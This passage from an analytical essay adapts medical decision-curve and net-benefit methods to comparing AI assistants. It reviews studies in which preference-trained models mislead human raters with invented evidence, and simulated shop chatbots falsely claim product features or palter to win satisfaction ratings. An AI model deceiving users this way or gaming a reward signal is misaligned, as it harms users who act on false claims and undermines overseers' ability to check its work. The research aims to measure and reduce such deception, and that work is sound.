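At a threshold of 50%, an undetected error cancels one accepted correct answer. Model A's net benefit is 0.630 − 0.120 = 0.510, and Model B's is 0.741 − 0.154 = 0.587. At 80%, each undetected error cancels four accepted correct answers, so net benefit falls to 0.150 for Model A and 0.125 for Model B. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so Model A at 80% is worth as much as an assistant with 150 accepted correct answers per 1,000 and no undetected errors.

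A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. Vickers and colleagues describe how to draw one for a statistical model that predicts disease. The analyst picks a threshold, counts every patient with a predicted risk at or above it as positive, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this over a range of thresholds. The curves for Models A and B cross at a threshold of about 77%, which is equivalent to the break-even weight of 3.3. Users who would act on less certainty are better off with Model B.

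The curves should also be compared with those for treating everybody and treating nobody, since a test that does worse than either has no use. In a dataset of 740 men with raised levels of a prostate cancer marker, 192 of whom had cancer, Vickers and colleagues found that a prediction model was better than a biopsy for every man at thresholds from about 10%, and better than no biopsies at thresholds up to about 90%. They suggest that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, so the model was the best choice for practically everyone.

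For an assistant, the simple strategies are to believe every answer or none. Believing none has a net benefit of zero. Believing every answer gives a different curve for each model:

| Threshold | Harm weight | A, answers judged | B, answers judged | A, all accepted | B, all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.625 | 0.725 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.400 | 0.560 |
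| 70% | 2.33 | 0.350 | 0.382 | 0.000 | 0.267 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.150 | 0.125 | −0.500 | −0.100 |
| 85% | 5.67 | −0.050 | −0.132 | −1.000 | −0.467 |

A user with a threshold below about 37% does best to accept every answer from Model B. Between about 37% and 77%, the best strategy is to use Model B and judge its answers. Model A is the best choice only between about 77% and 84%, and above 84% the user should not rely on either model. Keeping Model A, the older version, therefore helps only a fairly narrow band of users, those with harm weights between about 3.3 and 5.25. Users with higher weights need a better assistant or a better way of checking answers.

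Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, explains where these limits come from. A test is better than treating nobody when its positive predictive value is above the threshold, so Model A stops being useful at a threshold of 84.0% and Model B at 82.8%. A test is better than treating everybody when the share of sick people among those it clears is below the threshold. Of the answers that raters reject, 28% are correct for Model A and 37% for Model B, so rejecting answers does more harm than good at thresholds below these percentages.

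Hoessly also rewrites net benefit as a product. In the notation for assistants, with A for the approval rate and PPV for the positive predictive value,

Net benefit = A × (PPV − p) / (1 − p).

At a threshold of 50%, the reliability of accepted answers exceeds the threshold by 34 percentage points for Model A and 32.8 for Model B, but users accept 75% of Model A's answers and 89.5% of Model B's. Model B's higher acceptance rate more than makes up for its slightly lower reliability. At a threshold of 80%, the margins are 4 and 2.8 points, and the higher acceptance rate no longer makes up the difference. Accepting answers is therefore beneficial as long as they are reliable enough for the user's purpose. If their reliability is below the threshold, each additional acceptance at the same reliability adds to the loss.

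These comparisons ignore the burden of checking. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg describe a correction called test harm. The analyst asks how many patients a doctor would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one case, and subtracts the reciprocal of that number from net benefit. In *Evaluating a New Marker for Risk Prediction Using the Test Tradeoff*, Baker, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2012) present a related measure, the test tradeoff. It is the smallest number of tests that a person must be willing to trade for one true positive for testing to be worthwhile.

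At a threshold of 50%, judging Model A's answers instead of accepting them all raises net benefit by 0.110, so judging is worthwhile for someone willing to make about nine checks to gain one correct answer. For Model B the gain is only 0.027, which means 37 checks for each correct answer gained. A user with modest stakes could reasonably stop checking after upgrading to Model B, because its net benefit without checking is 0.560, still higher than Model A's with checking.

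### Where the analogy strains

Comparisons between medical tests depend on both tests being used on the same patients, or at least the same mix of patients. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) describes two tests for a disease that 70% of patients have. One has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the other has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a threshold of 80%, the more specific test is better, with a net benefit of 0.44 compared with 0.39. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, favours the more sensitive test because it has no term for the greater harm of unnecessary treatment.

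Weighting is unnecessary when one method misses fewer cases and raises no more false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, with no increase in false alarms. The AI-supported method was therefore preferable on these two outcomes, whatever the relative harm of a missed cancer and a false alarm. Each woman was in only one group, but random assignment gave both groups much the same risk of cancer.

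No such assignment can equalise two assistants. Even if both answer the same questions, they get different ones wrong, so the "prevalence" of correct answers is part of what the developer wants to compare. This causes trouble for measures that give credit for rejecting wrong answers. Rousson and Zumbrunn argue that doctors should also care about patients who go untreated, and define a net benefit for them:

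TN/n − (FN/n) × (1 − p)/p,

where TN is the number of true negatives and FN the number of false negatives. They add the two net benefits together to get an overall net benefit. For a fixed group of patients this is harmless, because all three measures always agree on which test is best.

The three measures can disagree for assistants. At a threshold of 50%, Model B scores 0.077 higher on ordinary net benefit, but Model A scores 0.083 higher on net benefit for the untreated. On the overall measure, Model A scores 0.620 and Model B 0.614. A true negative is a detected error, so Model A gets credit on the last two measures for the 180 wrong answers that raters caught, although users would have preferred correct answers. Suppose a developer replaced some accepted correct answers with blatant errors that every rater rejects. Users would be worse off, but the net benefit for the untreated would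 rise and the overall measure would stay the same. Ordinary net benefit would correctly fall, so it is the only one of the three that suits assistants.

Ordinary net benefit is also incomplete, because it leaves out the losses from rejected answers. *Tailored Bayes* gives the full expected utility of a test as the part that net benefit measures plus the expected utility of treating nobody. The second part depends only on how common the disease is, so it cancels when two tests are compared on the same patients. For an assistant, the second part is the utility of rejecting every answer, −r × a − c × (1 − a), where r and c are again the losses from a rejected correct answer and a detected error. Since a differs between Models A and B, this part doesn't cancel, and including it changes the comparison in Model B's favour by 0.08 × (c − r), the difference in accuracy times the difference between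 the two losses.

For example, suppose the penalty is 0 for rejecting a correct answer, 0.5 for a detected error and 4.5 for an undetected error. Accepting a wrong answer is then 4 units worse than rejecting it, so the threshold is 80%, and net benefit is higher for Model A (0.150) than for Model B (0.125). Including the missing part lowers these figures to 0.000 and 0.015, which puts Model B ahead. If r and c are equal, the missing part is the same for both models, and net benefit ranks them correctly as long as the threshold reflects both losses.

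A positive net benefit also doesn't prove that an assistant is worth using. In the example, Model A's net benefit is 0.150, but its total value to the user is zero. Net benefit compares using the model with asking every question and rejecting every answer. The realistic alternative is not to ask, which avoids the time spent on bad answers. Treating nobody is a sensible baseline in medicine because the patients are there whether or not anyone tests them.

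Another difference is that a statistical model can give each patient a probability, so doctors with different thresholds can use different cutoffs. The curves for Models A and B assume that raters accept the same answers whatever the stakes. Rousson and Zumbrunn show how much a fixed cutoff can matter, using data on 4,658 people from a long-running heart study, about 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. When the cutoff moved with the threshold, their fuller prediction model was better than treating everyone or no one at thresholds from roughly 15% to 50%. When they fixed the cutoff at about 31%, where the Youden index was highest, the advantage quickly disappeared as the threshold moved away from that value.

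People probably accept fewer answers when an error would be serious, so a single pair of rates will make both models look worse at high thresholds than they are for careful users. A study could reduce this problem by recording raters' confidence, as Wen and colleagues did, and calculating s and f for each cut-off. Raters' confidence would still have to match how often the answers are correct. Hoessly explains that when predicted probabilities are too high, people with a low true chance of disease get treated, and the rate of disease in the treated group can fall below the threshold. Too much confidence in fluent wrong answers would harm raters in the same way.

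An assistant that is told how bad each kind of mistake is may not adjust its answers correctly. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* with four models, a smaller and a larger version of both Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. The models rated 768 patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts stated how bad a missed case was relative to a false alarm, using 11 ratios and three phrasings. The ratings responded correctly to both the direction and the size of the ratio in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. These models are well behind current ones, so the result may not apply to newer assistants, but it is a reason to test whether an assistant acts on a stated threshold.

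A less visible assumption is that the value of each outcome doesn't depend on its probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss cases where this fails. One is a recurrent blood clot, which both defines the disease and is the event that treatment should prevent, so analysts risk counting it twice. With AI assistants, users' behaviour could link value and probability. If people give a more accurate model more serious work, each undetected error will do more harm on average, and a harm weight estimated from the old model's tasks will be too low for the new one.

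### Reclassification and relative utility

One alternative to net benefit is the net reclassification improvement (NRI), which measures how a new model moves people between risk categories. It is the sum of two differences. Among people who have the disease, the difference is the share who move up minus the share who move down. Among people who don't, it is the share who move down minus the share who move up. With a single cut-off, the NRI equals the change in sensitivity plus the change in specificity. From Model A to Model B, sensitivity rises by 5 points and specificity falls by 30, so the NRI would be −25 points.

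According to *Net Reclassification Improvement*, the NRI became popular because it is simple and easy to estimate, but its main weakness is that it counts improvements in either direction equally. Detecting one more of every hundred sick people counts as much as clearing one more of every hundred healthy people, however different the consequences and however rare the disease. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* adds that the result can vary widely with the number of risk categories. Assel and colleagues call the NRI debunked, citing work by Hilden and Gerds in which distorting a model's probabilities could improve its score. Vickers, one of the three authors, helped invent net benefit, but this objection doesn't depend on preferring his measure.

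One reply is to use a weighted NRI, which multiplies each kind of change by how common it is and how much it matters. Van Calster, Vickers and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of markers and risk prediction models*, conclude that measures that include the consequences of misclassification are suitable for comparing models and may change conclusions drawn from purely statistical measures. They recommend trying a range of thresholds. When models are compared on the same patients at a single threshold, with weights taken from that threshold, the weighted NRI ranks them exactly as net benefit does, so the choice between the two measures is mostly a matter of presentation.

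For assistants the two come apart again, because reclassification assumes that the new model changes only the sorting. Between Models A and B, the answers change as well. The difference in net benefit can be divided into a part due to raters' behaviour and a part due to accuracy:

| Change from Model A to Model B | Threshold 50% | Threshold 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' behaviour changes, accuracy stays at 70% | −0.055 | −0.325 |
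| Accuracy then rises to 78% | +0.132 | +0.300 |
| Total change in net benefit | +0.077 | −0.025 |

A weighted NRI calculated at Model A's accuracy would include only the first row and would make Model B look worse at both thresholds. The size of each part depends on which step comes first. If accuracy rises first, the two parts at 80% are +0.200 and −0.225. In either order, a large gain and a slightly larger loss leave Model B at a small disadvantage at 80%, so a modest improvement in how well users spot its errors would reverse the result.

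*Using relative utility curves to evaluate risk prediction* (2009) introduced relative utility, which expresses the gain from a test as a fraction of the gain from a perfect test. Both gains are measured from the better default at a given threshold, either treating everybody or treating nobody. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* gives a separate formula for each default. If the threshold is above the prevalence, the default is to treat nobody, and relative utility is net benefit divided by prevalence. If the threshold is below the prevalence, the default is to treat everybody, and the formula measures the improvement over that default.

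At a threshold of 50%, accepting everything from Model A has a net benefit of 0.400, and perfect judgement would raise this to 0.700. Actual raters reach 0.510, or 37% of the possible gain. For Model B, raters improve net benefit from 0.560 to 0.587 out of a possible 0.780, or 12% of the possible gain. Relative utility, which is this percentage, therefore favours Model A even though users are better off with Model B at this threshold. Because its starting point and maximum differ for each model, it measures how well people judge a given model's answers, not which model to choose. It could still help a developer decide where to focus, since a low figure suggests that better tools for checking would help a lot.

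### Whether to report confidence intervals

The inventors of decision curves disagree with many of the method's users about how to treat random error. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg argue that statistical significance matters little once someone has to choose. They compare the decision to choosing between two buses when hurrying home, where one averaged 30 minutes in past data and the other 35. The person should take the faster bus even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because they can't wait for better data. Confidence intervals may still help researchers decide whether to collect more data.

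Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty in an observed net benefit, because it comes from one sample and would differ in another. Vickers and colleagues had earlier accepted that doctors might want strong evidence before giving up an established practice. Some applied studies use intervals more strictly. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires* compared six models for identifying cognitive impairment in people with Parkinson's disease. One model had the highest or nearly the highest net benefit across the relevant thresholds, but the study advises caution because that model's confidence band overlapped with those of the others. Overlapping bands are a poor test of whether models differ, especially when all the models use the same patients and chance affects their results together. The comparison should use the interval for the difference in net benefit instead.

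Suppose a developer tests Models A and B on separate samples of 1,000 answers each and observes the rates in the example. At a threshold of 50%, Model B's advantage of 0.077 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.014 to 0.140, so it is probably real. At 80%, Model A's advantage of 0.025 has an interval from −0.123 to 0.173. Narrowing that interval enough to exclude zero would take about 35,000 answers from each model. Testing both models on the same questions would usually reduce that number.

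The bus argument is right that a developer who must choose today, for users with a threshold of 80%, should keep Model A. Without other evidence, the chance that it is the better model is about 63%. But developers rarely have to choose immediately, because the old version still works and a release can wait a few weeks for more testing. Knowing for certain which model was better would be worth, on average, about 19 accepted correct answers per 1,000 answers produced. For an assistant that answers millions of questions a day, that would easily justify paying people to judge several thousand more answers.

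## Human raters before and after preference training

The false positive rates of 40% for Model A and 70% for Model B are invented, but Wen and colleagues measured increases almost as large with human raters. They trained language models on rewards that imitated human judgement, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. Their experiment is the most direct evidence that such training can make errors harder to catch. A later team disputes what the experiment shows, because the training code left out most of the text that one of the models was supposed to answer questions about.

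### Reading questions and programs

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues reduced the four answer options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, the model had to write Python programs to solve problems from a collection called APPS. The starting models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, were small by 2024 standards.

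The team trained the reading model in two ways. In one, a task-specific reward model predicted how people would judge arguments about QuALITY questions. In the other, a general reward model predicted which of two answers users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, would prefer. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. The rule's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for true correctness and 0.63 between raters. The programming result therefore comes from a reward that imitates how people check programs, not one learned from their preferences.

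Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The team had dropped candidates who were careless or who blindly agreed with the model, so these raters were probably more careful than ordinary users. For each task, the team sampled 250 questions and had raters judge both versions' answers. Raters didn't know which version had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. Readers could consult the passage, but they had only three minutes, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so they could do little more than search for relevant lines.

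Accuracy barely changed in any of the three comparisons, while approval and the raters' mistakes both rose.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of answers misjudged | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

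Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the comparison, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible raters don't explain the increase. Raters also tried at least as hard with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the students, who had ten minutes, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

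Training also changed the errors themselves. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training. Raters often found the earlier version's inventions irrelevant, or noticed that an argument began in favour of one option and ended in favour of the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the invented quotations and statistics fitted the chosen answer. In programming, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running their own tests. One of these programs failed nearly three quarters of the official tests but passed every test the rater wrote. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed more than half of the official tests, yet raters often needed only one test to reject programs like it.

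Preference training led raters to accept more wrong answers with 100% confidence on reading tasks. On programming tasks, they accepted the extra wrong answers mainly with 75% confidence. A user who acted only when certain would therefore avoid many of the extra errors in programming, but not in reading.

Presentation can have this effect even when accuracy stays the same. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested several kinds of explanation with an AI system that was right half the time. It measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong (1 minus the positive predictive value). False trust was lowest when users saw both the strengths and the weaknesses of an answer, and much higher with one other kind of explanation. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reading model produced arguments only for the answer it had chosen.

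### From false positive rates to undetected errors

The false positive rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from the trained model failing on different, trickier questions. But this restriction leaves out errors that training introduced or removed, so the rates may not hold for wrong answers in general.

The team chose 200 of the 250 questions from cases where both versions were right or both were wrong, in balanced numbers, and the other 50 from cases where only one version was right. They then reweighted the judgements so that accuracy, approval and the misjudged share would reflect the ordinary mix of questions. Because of this sampling, the false positive rates are based on roughly 100 questions in each comparison. If the judgements are independent, each rise has a margin of error of about 13 points, so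 the true rise could be as small as 5 points in programming or 10 in reading.

Taking the rates at face value, one can calculate how much more accurate the trained models would have had to be. The undetected error share stays level only if errors fall by

1 − (false positive rate before / false positive rate after).

To keep undetected errors from increasing, the reading model trained with the task-specific reward would have had to eliminate about 37% of its errors, the one trained with the general reward about 33%, and the programming model about 38%.

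Applying the earlier formula for undetected errors to the reweighted figures gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on the questions both versions got wrong. If accuracy did not change, undetected errors rose by 8.4 points with the general reward and by about 14 points in programming, compared with the 10.8 points already calculated for the task-specific reward. Accepted correct answers rose by 1 point with the general reward, stayed level in programming and fell with the task-specific reward.

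Preference training would therefore have given users many more undetected errors and almost no benefit, so these models did not present the trade-off between Models A and B. If rejected answers do no harm, the untrained model is better at any harm weight above about 0.12 in the comparison with the general reward, and at any positive weight in the other two.

A full summary that weights outcomes by harm would still need counts of all four outcomes across the whole sample, with margins of error that account for the reweighting and for raters who each judged many answers. It would also need a harm weight, which this experiment cannot provide because nobody used the programs or acted on the reading answers.

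### Rewarding correctness instead

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had raters judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with rewards that imitated human judgement. This suggests that flaws in those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, produced most of the convincing errors.

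Training the reading model this way did nothing to improve its arguments, because the reward depended only on the chosen option. Many raters found the arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. Unsure ratings count as rejections, so they reduce undetected errors but also cause correct answers to be rejected. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports a similar tension in grade-school mathematics between how well a model performs and how easily human judges can follow its solutions. In programming, by contrast, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better.

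Wen and colleagues tested a way for developers who can't reward correctness directly to detect convincing errors automatically. The method looks for signs of falsehood in a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on the errors that arose in their study, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

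### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique in the blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. They found that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that the shortened story lacked enough information to settle the question in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story.

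The reading model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model had no text to check it against. Training could improve little except the plausibility of the argument. The critics put the original model's accuracy at about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, when random guessing between the two options would score 50%. When they repeated the original training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Many of the convincing errors that raters accepted were probably guesses with invented justifications.

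Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward training, this time giving both the language model and the reward model the full stories. They also switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can process longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They rewrote the reward model's instructions as well. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

The critique attributes the original failure entirely to the missing text, but one of its own tests doesn't fully fit that explanation. When the team kept the new model and instructions but removed the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had in the original. The full stories clearly account for most of the gain in accuracy, but the slight decline in the original must also have depended on the older model or its instructions.

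The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have favoured dense, unreadable programs. The critics did not repeat that training, and they doubt that these limits explain most of the effect. They did not rerun the task-specific reading version either, though its reward model had the same blind spot. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much one can infer from this experiment about the size of that incentive in normal practice.

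The original team's reply was published alongside an earlier version of the critique. They said that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that real raters with little time can't check a long article either, and that earlier studies of human oversight had also given judges less information than the model. They also argued that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They still regard the deception as unintended because they never instructed the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for it.

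The reply is persuasive about the reward model, since people often approve answers they haven't checked. It is less persuasive about the language model, because a developer who wanted an assistant to answer questions about stories would give it the stories. The paper had also described its training as standard practice. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it lists the language model's inputs the same way, even though that model received part of the story, so readers could hardly have noticed the difference. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how flawed rewards can suddenly change the way a model behaves, treats the result as a "powerful, real-world demonstration", but the result is better evidence of what happens when training gives a model little chance to be right.

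### What a rerun with raters might find

The corrected rerun shows that accuracy can rise a good deal under this kind of training, but it had no human raters, so it didn't measure whether the remaining errors became more convincing. A model could improve on both the reward and accuracy, as this one did, and still resemble Model B.

A gain in accuracy could reduce the share of answers with undetected errors even if raters missed a much larger proportion of errors. Suppose the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment with the general reward. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong, so undetected errors would make up about 23.8% of all answers. After training, 28% were wrong, so the undetected share would fall to about 19.7%.

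Total errors fall by 23 points in this example, but raters would have caught 19 points of those anyway, so undetected errors fall by only 4 points. The false positive rate would have to reach about 85% before undetected errors returned to their earlier level. Accepted correct answers would also increase unless raters became about a third less willing to accept them. If undetected errors fall and accepted correct answers rise, the trained model is better at any harm weight, provided that rejecting a correct answer is as bad as detecting an error and less bad than missing one.

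The borrowed rates could be wrong in either direction. A reward model that can see the story can penalise false quotations, which might keep the false positive rate well below 70%, but training may also remove the easy errors first and leave those that are hardest to verify. The borrowed rates also come from a model that was little better than guessing, so they are a weak guide to the errors of a model that is right 72% of the time.

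### Satisfied customers and bad purchases

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where only the user lacks the facts, unlike the disputed reading task, where the model lacked them. A chatbot in a simulated online shop helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot receives a table of the products' features, in which some entries may be blank, and the customer has to ask the chatbot about the features. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1. In the terms used for Models A and B, an unsuitable purchase has a harm weight of 1.

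The training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B rather than from people. It played customers who talked to two chatbots, made a purchase decision and said which shop had served them better. As training progressed, simulated satisfaction rose while customers' true utility fell. One version based on Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. In a typical failure, the chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that a cheap one had that resolution, although the table did not specify the resolution.

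Liang and colleagues compared this with hindsight simulation, in which the simulated customer finds out whether the purchase meets the requirement before judging the service. Because the product's real features determine this outcome, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating them. With this feedback, average satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Utility remained positive, at 0.12, when the small assistant's own model, rather than the larger one, simulated the outcomes. The method didn't remove every incentive to mislead. In one example, a chatbot described one suitable dishwasher but left out the prices and features of the others.

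They then tested both kinds of chatbot, based on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people recruited online. Participants rated the service right after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, and could keep or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
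| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have no reason to choose either chatbot. Yet customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have done better on average to buy nothing, even though the scale subtracts no more for a bad purchase than it adds for the best one. The human study had no group using the chatbot as it was before training, so it compares two training methods and doesn't measure the harm done by training on immediate feedback. It also used only ten shopping scenarios.

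The claim that satisfaction rises as utility falls during training therefore depends on the simulated customers. Liang and colleagues checked these against people in a separate study where 30 participants judged each of ten scenarios. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice every time, and its actions matched people's in 95% of cases. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but could plausibly occur even if the true rate of agreement were only about 75%.

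*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, looks more closely at what the trained chatbots said. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The researchers gave 3,600 shopping scenarios to a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. The cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted in a third of the scenarios and lacked it in another third. In the rest, the table didn't specify. A language model then classified the chatbot's statements.

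Before training, the chatbot claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where the product lacked it and 20.9% of cases where the table had no information about it. After training on immediate satisfaction, those figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. When the product did have the feature, correct claims rose from 87.5% to 97.8%. Averaged over the three equal groups, however, the share of statements that matched the table fell from about 71% to 44%. The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%.

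Training changed the chatbot's claims more than its estimates of the facts. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability it assigned to a statement, and compared this with what it told customers. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two, so 0 means the claims follow the estimates perfectly and 1 means they are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. More knowledge alone would not have fixed this chatbot, because much of what it told customers no longer depended on its estimates.

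Some of the damage came from paltering, the researchers' term for literally true statements that create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns while omitting its risks. With other kinds of misleading language held constant, paltering was associated with a drop in customer utility of 0.89 after training, compared with 0.49 before. Unsupported claims were associated with a drop of 0.53. A test that checked only whether each sentence was true would count many answers containing paltering as correct and miss what had become the most harmful kind of error in the shop.

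The frequency of such language is less certain because OpenAI's o3-mini model did the labelling. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 people, its labels matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases, but the people agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance. The increases were also much smaller outside the shop. Paltering became about 58% more frequent in the shop, but only about 8% more frequent on a set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant and 4% more frequent on political questions.

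## Whether errors become harder to spot as models improve

The reading, programming and shopping experiments studied small models given particular kinds of training. Developers also improve assistants by making them larger or by rewarding correct answers, and two studies from 2024 suggested that these methods can leave people with more undetected errors. The first, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Models that were larger or had more training in following instructions gave more correct answers, but they also declined to answer less often and frequently gave wrong answers to questions that earlier models had avoided. People who checked the answers often marked wrong ones as correct.

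If d is the share of questions that a model declines, the undetected error share becomes

u = (1 − a − d) × f,

where a is accuracy and f is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Suppose a model goes from 50% correct and 30% declined to 60% correct and none declined. Its errors double from 20% to 40% of all questions, so undetected errors double even if people are exactly as good at spotting them as before. Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.1 show that newer models can still change in this way.

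In the second study, *Prover-Verifier Games*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct results. The solutions themselves became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. The researchers then trained the model together with a small checking model, sometimes asking the first model to write convincing wrong solutions so that the checker would learn to catch them. This made the solutions easier for people to check, but accuracy rose only about half as much as under the first method. Kim and Lee (2026) call this kind of loss a "legibility tax" and propose a way to reduce it.

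### A score for how well explanations expose errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether errors become harder to spot across a wider range of models. They define error verifiability as how well an explanation helps a reader tell whether the answer is correct. To measure it, a rater first judges each answer without the explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, or cells:

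- wrong answers that the rater accepted (FP);
- wrong answers that the rater rejected (TN);
- correct answers that the rater rejected (FN);
- correct answers that the rater accepted (TP).

A rater then judges the same answers with their explanations. The score for each cell, such as v(FP), is the share of its answers that the rater now judges correctly. The overall score, balanced verifiability, is the plain average of the four:

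v(bal) = [v(FP) + v(TN) + v(FN) + v(TP)] / 4.

A rater who guessed, or who accepted every answer, would score 0.5 however accurate the model was. With an ordinary average over all answers, a rater who accepted everything from a 90% accurate model would score 0.9.

The researchers sampled 200 questions from each of five benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH500 (competition mathematics), and MMLU, MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA (factual knowledge). The raters were GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all small commercial language models.

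To see whether these raters resembled people, the team recruited 19 university students who had passed a screening test. The students judged 40 answers to MATH500 questions, ten from each cell. Each student saw eight answers with explanations and eight without, and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Their accuracy was 0.836 without explanations and 0.809 with them. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the difference has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points, so the study shows no clear harm or benefit from explanations.

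Agreement between the students and the model raters was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When judging an answer without its explanation, the models reached this level only if they reasoned first. The team therefore let them reason in that condition but made them reply at once when they had the explanation, so the scores reflect this difference in reasoning as well as the effect of the explanation.

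### What happens during training

The team studied two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, at four stages. The base model has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to favour answers that raters preferred over ones they rejected. The last stage is the released model.

On GSM8K, Tulu's score in the FP cell, which covers wrong answers that a rater can't catch without the explanation, fell from 0.717 after SFT to 0.602 after DPO. The explanation therefore exposed fewer of these errors after preference training. OLMo's score in the same cell fell less, from 0.612 to 0.574. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes wrong explanations more fluent, removing cues that they are wrong.

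The overall score says nothing about how many errors users miss, because wrong answers make up half of it however rare they become. A rough estimate is possible from the scores for the separate cells. If the wrong answers divide equally between FP and TN, then

f = 1 − [v(FP) + v(TN)] / 2,

and multiplying f by the error rate gives the undetected error share. For Tulu on GSM8K the results are as follows.

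| Stage | Accuracy | v(bal) | v(FP) | v(TN) | Estimated f | Estimated undetected error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| SFT | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 20.6% | 7.0% |
| DPO | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 28.7% | 5.1% |
| Released | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 25.7% | 3.0% |

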